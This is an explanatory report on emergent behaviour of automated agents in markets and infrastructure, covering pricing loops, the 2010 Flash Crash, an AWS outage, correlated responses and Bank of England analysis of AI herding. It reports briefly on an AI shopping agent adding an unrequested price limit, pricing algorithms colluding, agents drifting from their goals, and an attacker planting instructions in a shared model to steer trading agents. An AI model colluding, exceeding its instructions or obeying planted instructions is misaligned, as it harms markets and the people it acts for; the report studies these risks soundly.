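# Unintended emergent behaviour of autonomous AI agents in markets and infrastructure

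## What unintended emergent behaviour is, and where agents now act

Unintended emergent behaviour is a pattern or strategy in software's actions that nobody specified or intended. It can come from a single program or from interactions among many. It matters in markets and infrastructure because software now sets prices, places trades, buys goods and changes computer systems, often without a person reviewing the action first. Economists, financial regulators and computer scientists have each studied parts of the problem using their own vocabulary, so the terms need defining first.

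### Agents and emergence

An agent is software that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in the Fraunhofer FOKUS study *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, also use the word broadly, for anything from a heating controller to a program that drives a car. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tend to reserve it for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the line is not always clear. The broad definition is more useful for markets and infrastructure because much of the automation there is older than any language model.

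A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) connected to tools such as email, payments or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes how such an agent runs. The model writes a plan. Software around the model, called the "harness", turns the model's output into an action, such as a search or a payment, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. This loop then repeats. A chatbot that answers once and stops has no loop, so it is not an agent. The loop lets the system drop a failed method and try another, which makes it useful but also hard to predict. Reid and colleagues caution that saying an agent "plans", "decides" or "finds" means only that its outputs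 look like what a human doing those things would produce.

For agents, emergent behaviour means a pattern or strategy that nobody specified and that arises from learning, the pursuit of a goal or interaction. Darius and colleagues use a narrower definition that counts only interaction, where the whole behaves differently from its parts in a way that cannot be deduced from them. Their definition excludes cases in which a single agent finds a strange way of doing its job, including several of the best-known ones.

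The term "unintended emergent behaviour" excludes bugs, human misuse and strategies that the owner asked for. Suppose an online shop uses a program to price its kettles. If a programmer misplaces a decimal point and the program offers a £30 kettle at £3, that is a bug. The program has departed from its specification, and correcting one line fixes it. If a former employee logs in with an old password and lowers the price so that a friend can buy cheaply, that is misuse. If the owner tells the program to match the cheapest rival, and it does so until the shop loses money on every kettle, the program is following the owner's strategy.

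Now suppose the owner asked only for the highest profit over the year, and a rival shop runs a similar program. After some months both shops sell the kettle at £38, because each program has learned that a price cut earns little once the other responds. This behaviour is emergent because neither owner chose the policy and no coding error or intruder caused it.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The owner asked for profit without saying how to get it, and the looser the instruction, the more room it leaves for methods he would not have chosen. One could still argue that by asking for profit he ordered the high price. Real incidents also mix the categories, as when a bug or an intruder sets off a chain of reactions among other programs that nobody, not even the intruder, had planned.

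### Three ways in which it arises

The simplest source of unintended emergent behaviour is a single agent that finds unplanned means to its goal. In November 2026 Reuters gave Muse, Meta's shopping agent, a budget of $200 and asked it to buy presents for five fictional relatives. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), the story as carried by bdnews24, reports that Muse tried and failed three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, then bought from a competitor, Sephora. When the journalists asked for athletic shoes, Muse set a limit of $60 to protect the budget and suggested a single brand, although two better-known brands sell plenty of shoes below that price. The journalists had asked for neither the change of shop nor the price limit. Both were trivial, and Muse sought approval before completing a purchase. The same flexibility matters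 more when the obstacle is a security control and the agent has free access to a company's servers.

A second source is adaptation between agents, as with the two kettle programs. What works for one agent depends on what the others do, and they are changing too. The result need not be harmful. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, in which rewarded actions become more likely) settled on shared conventions, even when this somewhat hindered their own objectives. Darius and colleagues point out that whether a pattern is good or bad depends on the purpose of the whole system, because components that each do well can add up to a system that does badly.

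The remaining source is the combination of simple systems, which can behave unlike any of its parts even when each part works properly and none learns or adapts. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A further model described road scenes to both, and each chose its action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training, although each had learned a sound rule. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to ease such problems. GPT-3.5 is old, but its weakness explains little of the failure, since the copies without the special training mostly cleared a path.

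### The scheme of Hammond and colleagues

Hammond and colleagues, a group of 44 researchers whose report the Cooperative AI Foundation published, offer the fullest classification of what can go wrong among several agents. They begin with three failure modes, which depend on what the agents want and on whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together.
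- Conflict: agents with different but overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none.
- Collusion: agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete.

More capable agents should miscoordinate less. But conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, and greater capability may make their outcomes worse.

Seven risk factors can then lead to these failures:

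- Information asymmetries: what one agent knows and another does not leads to deception, conflict or crossed purposes.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or in their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable swings.
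- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss gains that both sides could have had.
- Emergent agency: harmless systems, once combined, show goals or abilities that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack and new weak points.

Hammond and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete or that its entries are mutually exclusive. For example, they file the German retail petrol market, where they report collusion between pricing algorithms, under one failure mode and two risk factors (selection pressures and emergent agency). They file the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, under two risk factors but no failure mode. Classifying failures by agents' goals is of little use for a crash that no agent was aiming at. The list also deliberately excludes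 risks that would arise in much the same way with a single agent, so it does not cover Muse's change of shop.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence from a petrol market is very different from evidence from a pair of simulated cars. Hammond and colleagues therefore label each of their cases by its origin. A similar division, into four grades, suits agents in markets and infrastructure.

In live use, the agent was doing its ordinary work and nobody had staged the event. Such a case proves that the behaviour can happen outside a laboratory, but it often does little to show why, because nobody held the other conditions fixed and we only learn of the cases that somebody noticed. In a test on real systems, people arrange the situation, but the shops, money or servers are real. The Muse trial was a test of this kind, with fictional relatives but real purchases.

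A simulation replaces the world with a software model, as in the driving experiment. Researchers can run it forty times and change one thing, which makes it the best of the four at isolating a cause, but it does not show how often the same thing happens in reality. A thought experiment is a reasoned scenario that nobody has run. Darius and colleagues use one when they describe an electricity network in which trading agents herd together or collude. Such a scenario can show that a danger is coherent, but not how often it occurs.

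### Where agents act in late 2026

Shopping has the most figures, and they seem to contradict one another because they count different things. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week to Cyber Monday, or 21% of the total, including through recommendations, according to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in visits to American shops from AI services on Cyber Monday, but this figure counts people following a link. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) notes that Adobe does not give the share of all visits that came from AI services.

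Agents complete a much smaller number of purchases. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) put agents' orders on the fraud-prevention company's network at 197 times the level of the previous peak season, though the earlier number must have been tiny. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found orders by agents at 55% of the retailers it studied but put agents' share of all purchases well below 1%, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*, a Turkish news report. That share is the closest of these figures to a measure of how much buying agents do, though it is reported second-hand. A Salesforce manager said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that about 8% of shoppers had let an agent buy for them. bdnews24 gives 39% for China, but that figure comes from a different company's report, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

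Agents' spending through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, Coin-Turk reports, while all American online retail spending more than tripled. If Link is typical, agents' share of online spending fell. Many agents still work under close supervision. Walmart opened its shop to Muse on 24 November, and PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) describes controls that let customers set spending limits and approve purchases. Payments on blockchains look more autonomous. Agents made 68.3 million of them in the third quarter, worth $3.7 million in total. Because the average payment was only about five cents, people probably did not approve each one.

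Pricing agents are often simple programs that track rivals' prices and adjust their owner's price in response, without using a language model. German petrol stations have used such programs.

Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England on 30 June, that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research". She added that this could change quickly, and warned that agents reacting alike could amplify market swings. *AI in Trading* (FMSB, 2026) was her source for how firms use AI now. It is a February review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, based on discussions with its members. It reports that many firms already automate most of their trading decisions, but that AI sits mainly in smaller modules that forecast prices or estimate how easily an asset will trade, while conventional code deals with the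 market under human supervision. FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading and called autonomous interaction between AI systems "not yet a reality".

So the low-risk tasks are those given to *autonomous AI*. Markets are also full of ordinary algorithms that split a large order and trade it through the day with nobody approving each trade, and these are agents in the broad sense too. Hammond and colleagues had written a year earlier that groups of advanced agents, though still rare, were trading million-dollar assets. That is consistent with FMSB's account if those groups work outside the firms it consulted.

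Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says that 52% of firms across finance were experimenting with agentic AI, though experimenting is a long way from live use. The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on a survey of 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. The firms volunteered and assessed themselves, and the centre warns that those keen on AI were probably more likely to respond.

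The same survey found the most mature use in software engineering, where 42% had fully deployed AI. Language-model agents reach computing infrastructure mainly through this work. The figure covers all AI, though, and writing code is a different job from running the cloud servers that execute it. On those servers, simple rules have long added machines when traffic rises and removed them when it falls, without approval. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, report that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately, apart from coding agents that start helper agents for parts of a task. But agents working for different people do meet in shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' own agents have begun to use company services as customers. Because nobody designed these encounters, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much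 common governance the agents are under.

Power systems have relied for decades on very simple agents, such as relays that disconnect an overloaded line. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed energy management among the near-future applications of more advanced agents. But even a relay with no intelligence affects its neighbours, because when it disconnects one line, the current shifts to the others.

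## Feedback loops between automated systems

When a relay disconnects an overloaded power line, the current shifts to other lines. If those lines are already near their limits, the extra current trips their relays too, and a blackout can spread even though the relays only follow fixed rules. Programs with fixed rules can drive one another in a similar way through a feedback loop, in which one program's actions affect the others and their responses become new input to the first.

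### Loop gain

Feedback usually steadies a system. For example, a rule that adds servers when a website slows down counteracts the slowdown. Problems can begin when feedback reinforces a disturbance instead. Whether the disturbance then grows or fades depends on whether it returns larger or smaller after each pass through the loop.

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. If the gain is G, a disturbance of size d becomes G × d after one trip and Gⁿ × d after n trips. When G is between 0 and 1, the disturbance shrinks with each trip, and the original disturbance and all its returns add up to d ÷ (1 − G). A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the total effect, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but in both cases the total levels off. When G is greater than 1, the disturbance grows with each trip, and this runaway growth continues until something changes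 the loop.

The gain of a feedback loop is the product of the gains of its parts, so an engineer who examines one part and finds it harmless has learned little about the loop as a whole.

### A book about flies

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a real runaway pricing loop. A colleague in Eisen's biology laboratory wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* (1992), which was out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen thought it was a joke. The next day, both new copies were listed at nearly $2.8 million.

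The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were established traders with thousands of customer ratings. Eisen tracked their prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged 27% more because it did not own the book. If a customer who trusted its ratings placed an order, bordeebook would buy a copy elsewhere, and the mark-up would cover that cost.

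One full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price doubled roughly every three rounds. At that rate, a $100 book would cost about $1,080 after ten rounds, $1.35 million after forty and $23.7 million after about 52, which is a little over seven weeks at one round a day. Nobody recorded where the climb started, but Eisen's observations fit the arithmetic closely. The $3,536,675.57 he saw early on is eight rounds below the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

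Neither rule would have driven the price up alone. Against a rival who undercut by 0.17%, any regular mark-up above about 0.17% would have raised the price, though smaller mark-ups would have done so more slowly. Other pairs of rules can push prices down. In *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, Hern (2012) relays a *Financial Times* report that some sellers' software can hold a price $1 below a rival's. If two sellers used that rule, they would form a loop with a gain of exactly 1, and their prices would fall by $2 each round.

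On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. Eisen writes only that somebody noticed, while The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath. The programs could not have stopped themselves, because neither checked whether a price made sense. bordeebook's new price was still 1.27 times profnath's, so its rule had evidently survived the reset. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, prices would have started climbing again.

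### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A feedback loop in a financial market can strengthen or weaken within seconds, because the effect of a sale on the price depends on how many buyers are waiting. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) is an edited summary with a timeline precise to the second.

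Investors were nervous that day about European government debt. Much of the trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on or insure against moves in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting E-mini buy orders had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge a holding of shares. Regulators did not name the company, though many people blamed Waddell & Reed. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When the company made a sale of this size within the previous year, it combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes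 for the entire sale this time.

The fund's program sold faster when trading volume rose, a rule that makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. But the likely buyers of its early batches included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their holdings. During those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of total trading volume. The higher volume led the fund's program to sell faster, although other investors had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, interprets the episode as a feedback loop in which selling raised volume, which then sped up selling.

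Under the 9% rule, the loop could keep itself going by this route alone only if each contract the program sold led to more than 11 contracts of trading (1 ÷ 0.09) in the next minute, which would be a lot on an ordinary afternoon. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, so much of the volume did not reflect any wish to own the contracts. The fund's sales did not cause all of that trading, so these figures do not prove that the loop passed that threshold.

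The fall in prices also caused further falls. Buyers who would normally have stepped in became unable or unwilling to buy, and with fewer buy orders waiting, each sale lowered the price by more. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of their morning level, and its price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the safeguard works. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. The safeguard halts the market when a chain of these orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. During the halt traders can enter, change and cancel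 orders, but no trades go through, and the market reopens with an auction. For five seconds, programs had no new trades to react to, which interrupted the feedback loop. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of the order into a recovering market. The size of the order cannot by itself explain the collapse, because the rest of the market responded differently to the later sales.

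A second crisis then followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically after large price moves so that people could check whether the data were right. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed a large part of the market's buyers and sellers. Investors' orders to trade at any available price were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, some as low as one cent and others as high as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Chicago halt had stopped all participants at once and restarted trading through an auction, whereas these firms paused separately while the market stayed open, leaving very few participants.

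### The dispute about the cause

The regulators' staffs put the fund's sale at the start of the chain, but this did not settle who was to blame, even within the CFTC. Bart Chilton, one of its commissioners, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the report, that there was "no one culprit". The staffs' figures partly support him. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were not trading for quick resale sold a net total of more than 80,000 E-mini contracts, and the fund's program accounted for less than half of that.

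Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would trade at once, as Kirilenko and colleagues report. If the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers to take them, it was not using up the scarce buy orders, and someone else was driving the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that about half of its sell orders waited for buyers and the other half were orders to sell immediately. This is hard to reconcile with Nanex's claim, but it also means the sale was less aggressive than "sell at any price" suggests.

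Accounts also differ on how much the high-frequency traders contributed. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse. Their programs habitually take the last few contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. This speeds up price changes slightly in a calm market, but in a falling market it adds to the fall, and the greater volatility makes the programs act faster still. In the abstract of the later journal version, the researchers instead emphasise their finding that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

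Those statements are compatible, and the later one is more interesting for the study of feedback. A program can behave the same way it did the day before and still contribute to a crash, because the market around it has changed. The paper and the regulators' report do not independently confirm each other, however, because the regulators' staffs based their account of the trigger partly on the paper's first draft.

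In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that he had also contributed to the crash. If the allegation is right, part of the pressure on the market came from deliberate misuse, but the reaction of everyone else's programs was unintended. The dispute is mostly about what started the feedback loop, and much less about whether there was one.

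### An empty address record

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents computing power to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its northern Virginia region had a failure that lasted more than fourteen hours. The failure took the messaging service Signal offline for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) is detailed, but it is the company's account of its own failure.

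The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. To reach it, a computer looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS) and receives a list of numerical addresses. Because the machines behind these addresses change, AWS updates the records automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They work independently, so that the failure of one does not stop the updates.

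Shortly before midnight, Pacific time, events took this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it. Unusual delays held it up, and it kept retrying.
2. In the meantime the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every address record and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
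4. At the same time the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now the result of that check was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the active one. All the addresses disappeared from the record.
6. With its active plan missing, the system was in a state in which no Enactor could apply a new one. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

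This was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process finishes first. Two programs, each following its instructions, together produced a record that neither would have produced alone. It was not a runaway loop, since nothing grew from one round to the next. Loops formed afterwards, and they help explain why the outage lasted until the next afternoon even though engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

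One feedback loop involved the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a "lease" on each server, which it must renew every few minutes, and AWS cannot start new virtual machines on a server without one. While the DynamoDB database was unreachable, renewals failed and leases expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them across the whole region at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt went back into the queue as new work, which made further failures more likely. The system could make no progress, and AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines to empty the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

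The backlog then moved to network configuration. New virtual machines started before the network had received their settings, so automatic health checks sometimes failed them and sometimes passed them. Each failure removed working equipment from the address records, and each pass put it back. These repeated changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, and the delays led other automation to take more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic removal. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across machines, can remove in this way. Such a limit would lower the gain when many checks fail together.

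### What the cases have in common

The programs in these events followed rules short enough to state in a sentence or two, and people could reconstruct afterwards how the rules had interacted. None of the events involved a language model or depended on a program that learned a new strategy as it ran.

Each part also worked as written, though the design could still contain mistakes. AWS itself calls its race condition a defect, and a second check on the plan's age as the Enactor wrote its changes would probably have prevented it. It is therefore hard to separate a bug from emergent behaviour here. But a single Enactor tested alone would have applied plans correctly, and bordeebook's pricing rule tested against a rival with a fixed price would have produced a steady mark-up of 27%. The faults appeared only when the programs ran together, and in the AWS case only with unlucky timing.

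Each program acted on information about only part of the system. The booksellers' rules used the rival's price but not the price history or the value of the book. The fund's program measured volume but not whether the contracts were reaching buyers who meant to keep them. The delayed Enactor relied on an earlier comparison that was no longer true. The problem was worse in the two market cases because the programs belonged to different firms, which had no reason to show each other their rules. Amazon owned every part of its system but still did not foresee how the parts would interact.

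Speed also mattered, but only relative to how quickly people could respond. The E-mini fell about 5% in 13 minutes, too quickly for many participants to work out whether the prices were real, and a rule the exchange had set in advance was needed to interrupt the fall. The book's price changed only once a day, so either seller could have stopped the loop on any morning for weeks if anyone had looked.

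## Many agents reacting in the same way at once

Programs can also act together without influencing one another. If a manufacturer ships ten thousand thermostats with the same schedule, they all turn the heating on at six in the morning, although none receives a signal from another. This is a correlated response, in which many agents take the same action at the same time because they have something in common. A correlated response does not require a feedback loop, but it can start one, because the combined action causes a far larger disturbance than any single agent could.

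Agents that run on the same language model tend to interpret the same text in the same way. Agents with different models can still act alike if they use the same data feed, and an error in that feed then misleads all of them. Default settings can also make agents act alike, because many customers never change them. An outside event, such as a power cut or a surprise rise in interest rates, can reach every agent at once. These causes often work together. For example, a shared emergency setting has no effect until an event triggers it.

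### How a small correlation adds up

Suppose that each of N agents takes an action whose size varies with a standard deviation of s, a measure of spread. Suppose too that the actions of any two agents have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the agents' total action, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then:

N · s² · (1 + (N − 1) · r)

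The agents' individual variances, s² each, add up to N · s². Each agent is also paired with the N − 1 others, and every such pairing adds r · s². The number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so even a very small r matters when there are many agents.

In a simple example, 10,000 trading agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability. A purchase counts as +1 and a sale as −1, so the standard deviation of each action, s, is 1. If the agents act independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is √10,000, or 100 shares. If the correlation between any two agents' actions, r, is only 0.01, the variance of the total is 10,000 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) = 1,009,900, and the standard deviation is about 1,005 shares. The typical imbalance is about ten times as large, although the correlation would be hard to notice by comparing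 two of the agents.

One way to get a correlation of 0.01 is for each agent to follow a common signal one time in ten, at random, and ignore it otherwise. Any two agents then follow it together only one time in a hundred. But each time the signal appears, about 1,000 of the 10,000 agents follow it, and they all trade in the same direction.

Adding more agents does little to smooth this out. At r = 0.01, the average action of 10,000 agents is only as steady as that of about 99 independent ones, and adding more agents could never make it steadier than the average of 100. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar point about trading agents that run on one model. It considers an attacker who plants an instruction that works on the model, or corrupts a data feed, so that all the agents act in the same direction. More agents on the same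 model would only make the target more valuable. An attack is misuse, but an accidental trigger, such as a garbled headline, could also affect all the agents through their shared model.

The value of r can also change abruptly. Agents with the same emergency rule may act independently for years and then all act together in an emergency. An estimate of r based only on the years before the emergency would be near zero.

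### Data centres, driverless cars and car chargers

In July 2024, faults on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip several times in quick succession. Data centres protect their computers with equipment that switches to batteries and generators when the voltage falls. At many sites this equipment switched over at almost the same time, with no learning system involved, and the grid lost a large block of demand that no grid operator had disconnected. Power stations were then supplying more than customers were using, which pushed up the grid's frequency and voltage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the event.

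The data centres had similar protection settings and responded to the same trigger. Some of the equipment counted voltage dips and, after several in a short time, kept its site on backup power until staff manually reconnected the site to the grid. This precaution is sensible for a single data centre, whose disconnection causes little trouble for other grid users.

Another live case did involve a learning system, although learning does not explain what went wrong. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm the situation before they proceed. Normally few cars ask at once, but during the blackout many did, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars ran the same software, reacted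 to the same blackout and relied on the same group of staff. They use machine learning to interpret the road, but they did not learn to request confirmation, which Waymo had designed as a precaution.

Many electric car owners set their chargers to start when cheap night-time electricity begins, so the tariff switches on many chargers at once, even though their timers are simple and learn nothing. To prevent this foreseeable problem, UK rules require smart chargers to add a randomised delay. If 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each started at midnight, they would instantly add 70 megawatts of demand. If each waited for a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 7 megawatts a minute, giving the grid time to respond.

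The delay keeps the cars from all starting to charge at once, though they still use the same amount of electricity. It causes almost no inconvenience, because a sleeping owner does not mind whether charging begins at midnight or at seven minutes past. It would suit the other two cases less well. A data centre's protection must act within a fraction of a second, though its return to the grid could be staggered, and a car that waits a random length of time before asking for help blocks the road while it waits. Delay is even harder to use in a financial market, where the first agent to sell gets the best price.

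### The Bank of England's argument

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024) set out how trading agents might come to act alike. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to financial stability. He called his analysis an extended thought experiment and said he was not describing anything he saw in the market at the time.

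Hall imagines a neural network called "Val", which estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. If Val does better than human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave. Prices become more accurate for a while. But as more money follows one strategy, each trade earns less, and firms borrow more to keep up their returns, which leaves them more exposed when conditions change.

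His precedent is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders. In the mid-1990s other funds and banks hired mathematicians to pursue the same kind of profit. Crises in Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 ended the boom. The fund almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had to coordinate a rescue.

Hall's case for higher correlation depends on firms agreeing on the best design for a trading model. If the models can also take in all the readable data, he argues, nobody will have a financial reason to pay for a different one. Human traders each understand only part of what is going on, which keeps their views diverse. A market of near-perfect models would lose that diversity and so be less able to absorb a surprise.

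The assumption that firms will settle on one design is the weak step in this argument. A strategy earns less when everybody uses it, so a firm should gain by being different. That gain may come too late, as it seems to have in the 1990s, when funds copied one another for years before they lost money. Hall describes the move towards higher correlation as his intuition about the medium term. He thinks it quite possible that new AI models will make the market more diverse at first and less diverse only later.

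Hall's argument about stop-loss rules, which sell a holding once its losses reach a set limit, applies even to agents with different designs. Two agents with opposite forecasts may own the same asset for different reasons, but if their limits are similar, a sharp fall makes both of them sell. Hall cites flash crashes, the best known of which happened in 2010, as a worrying precedent for agents that hold much more than high-frequency traders do.

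By June 2026 Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, was applying the argument to agents that devise and carry out their own trading strategies. She said that similar responses to the same prompts or triggers would be more dangerous if the agents drifted from their original goals. The remedies she raised included building public policy goals into agents' objectives and "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. In November Hall warned that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He also raised collusion, which has a different mechanism.

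*Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in April the committee found no AI deployment that posed a systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. In November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

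The same article gives figures from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. The article also reports that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures are more reassuring about runaway agents than about correlation, because if people at many firms usually accept similar advice from similar models, their trades will be correlated even though a person approves each one.

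In markets, a common rule can already make investors sell together. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) reports that leveraged exchange-traded funds can amplify falls in share prices, and cites recent trading in South Korea as evidence. Such a fund borrows to multiply the market's daily return. Suppose it promises twice the return and has £100 of investors' money, so it holds £200 of shares. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth £190 and the investors' money falls to £90. The fund now needs only £180 of shares to double the return, so it sells £10 worth into a falling market, and every other fund with the same promise sells too.

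The committee also found that some hedge funds amplified a fall in AI companies' shares after the American midterm elections by selling to reduce their borrowing. Both episodes had limited effects on other markets. The selling by the exchange-traded funds follows from simple arithmetic and does not require AI.

The Bank is studying language-model agents directly with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The project will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlation. According to a BIS outline, it will also run tests under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour. The work was still under way in June, so it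 does not yet support either side of the argument.

### Do language-model traders herd?

"Herding" can mean that traders copy one another, or that they reach the same decision because they have the same information and process it in the same way. Experiments need to distinguish between the two.

In a typical laboratory experiment on herding, each participant receives a private, imperfect hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did and then decides whether to trade. Participants herd if they follow the others against their own hint. In 2025 Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated a classic experiment of this kind with language models. The models relied more on their private hints and herded less than the professionals in the original study, according to *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026).

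This is good evidence that language models don't necessarily copy a crowd. But each participant in the experiment gets its own hint, whereas a real company announcement reaches everyone in the same words. Thousands of copies of an agent can therefore react to it in the same way, even if none of them looks at what other traders do.

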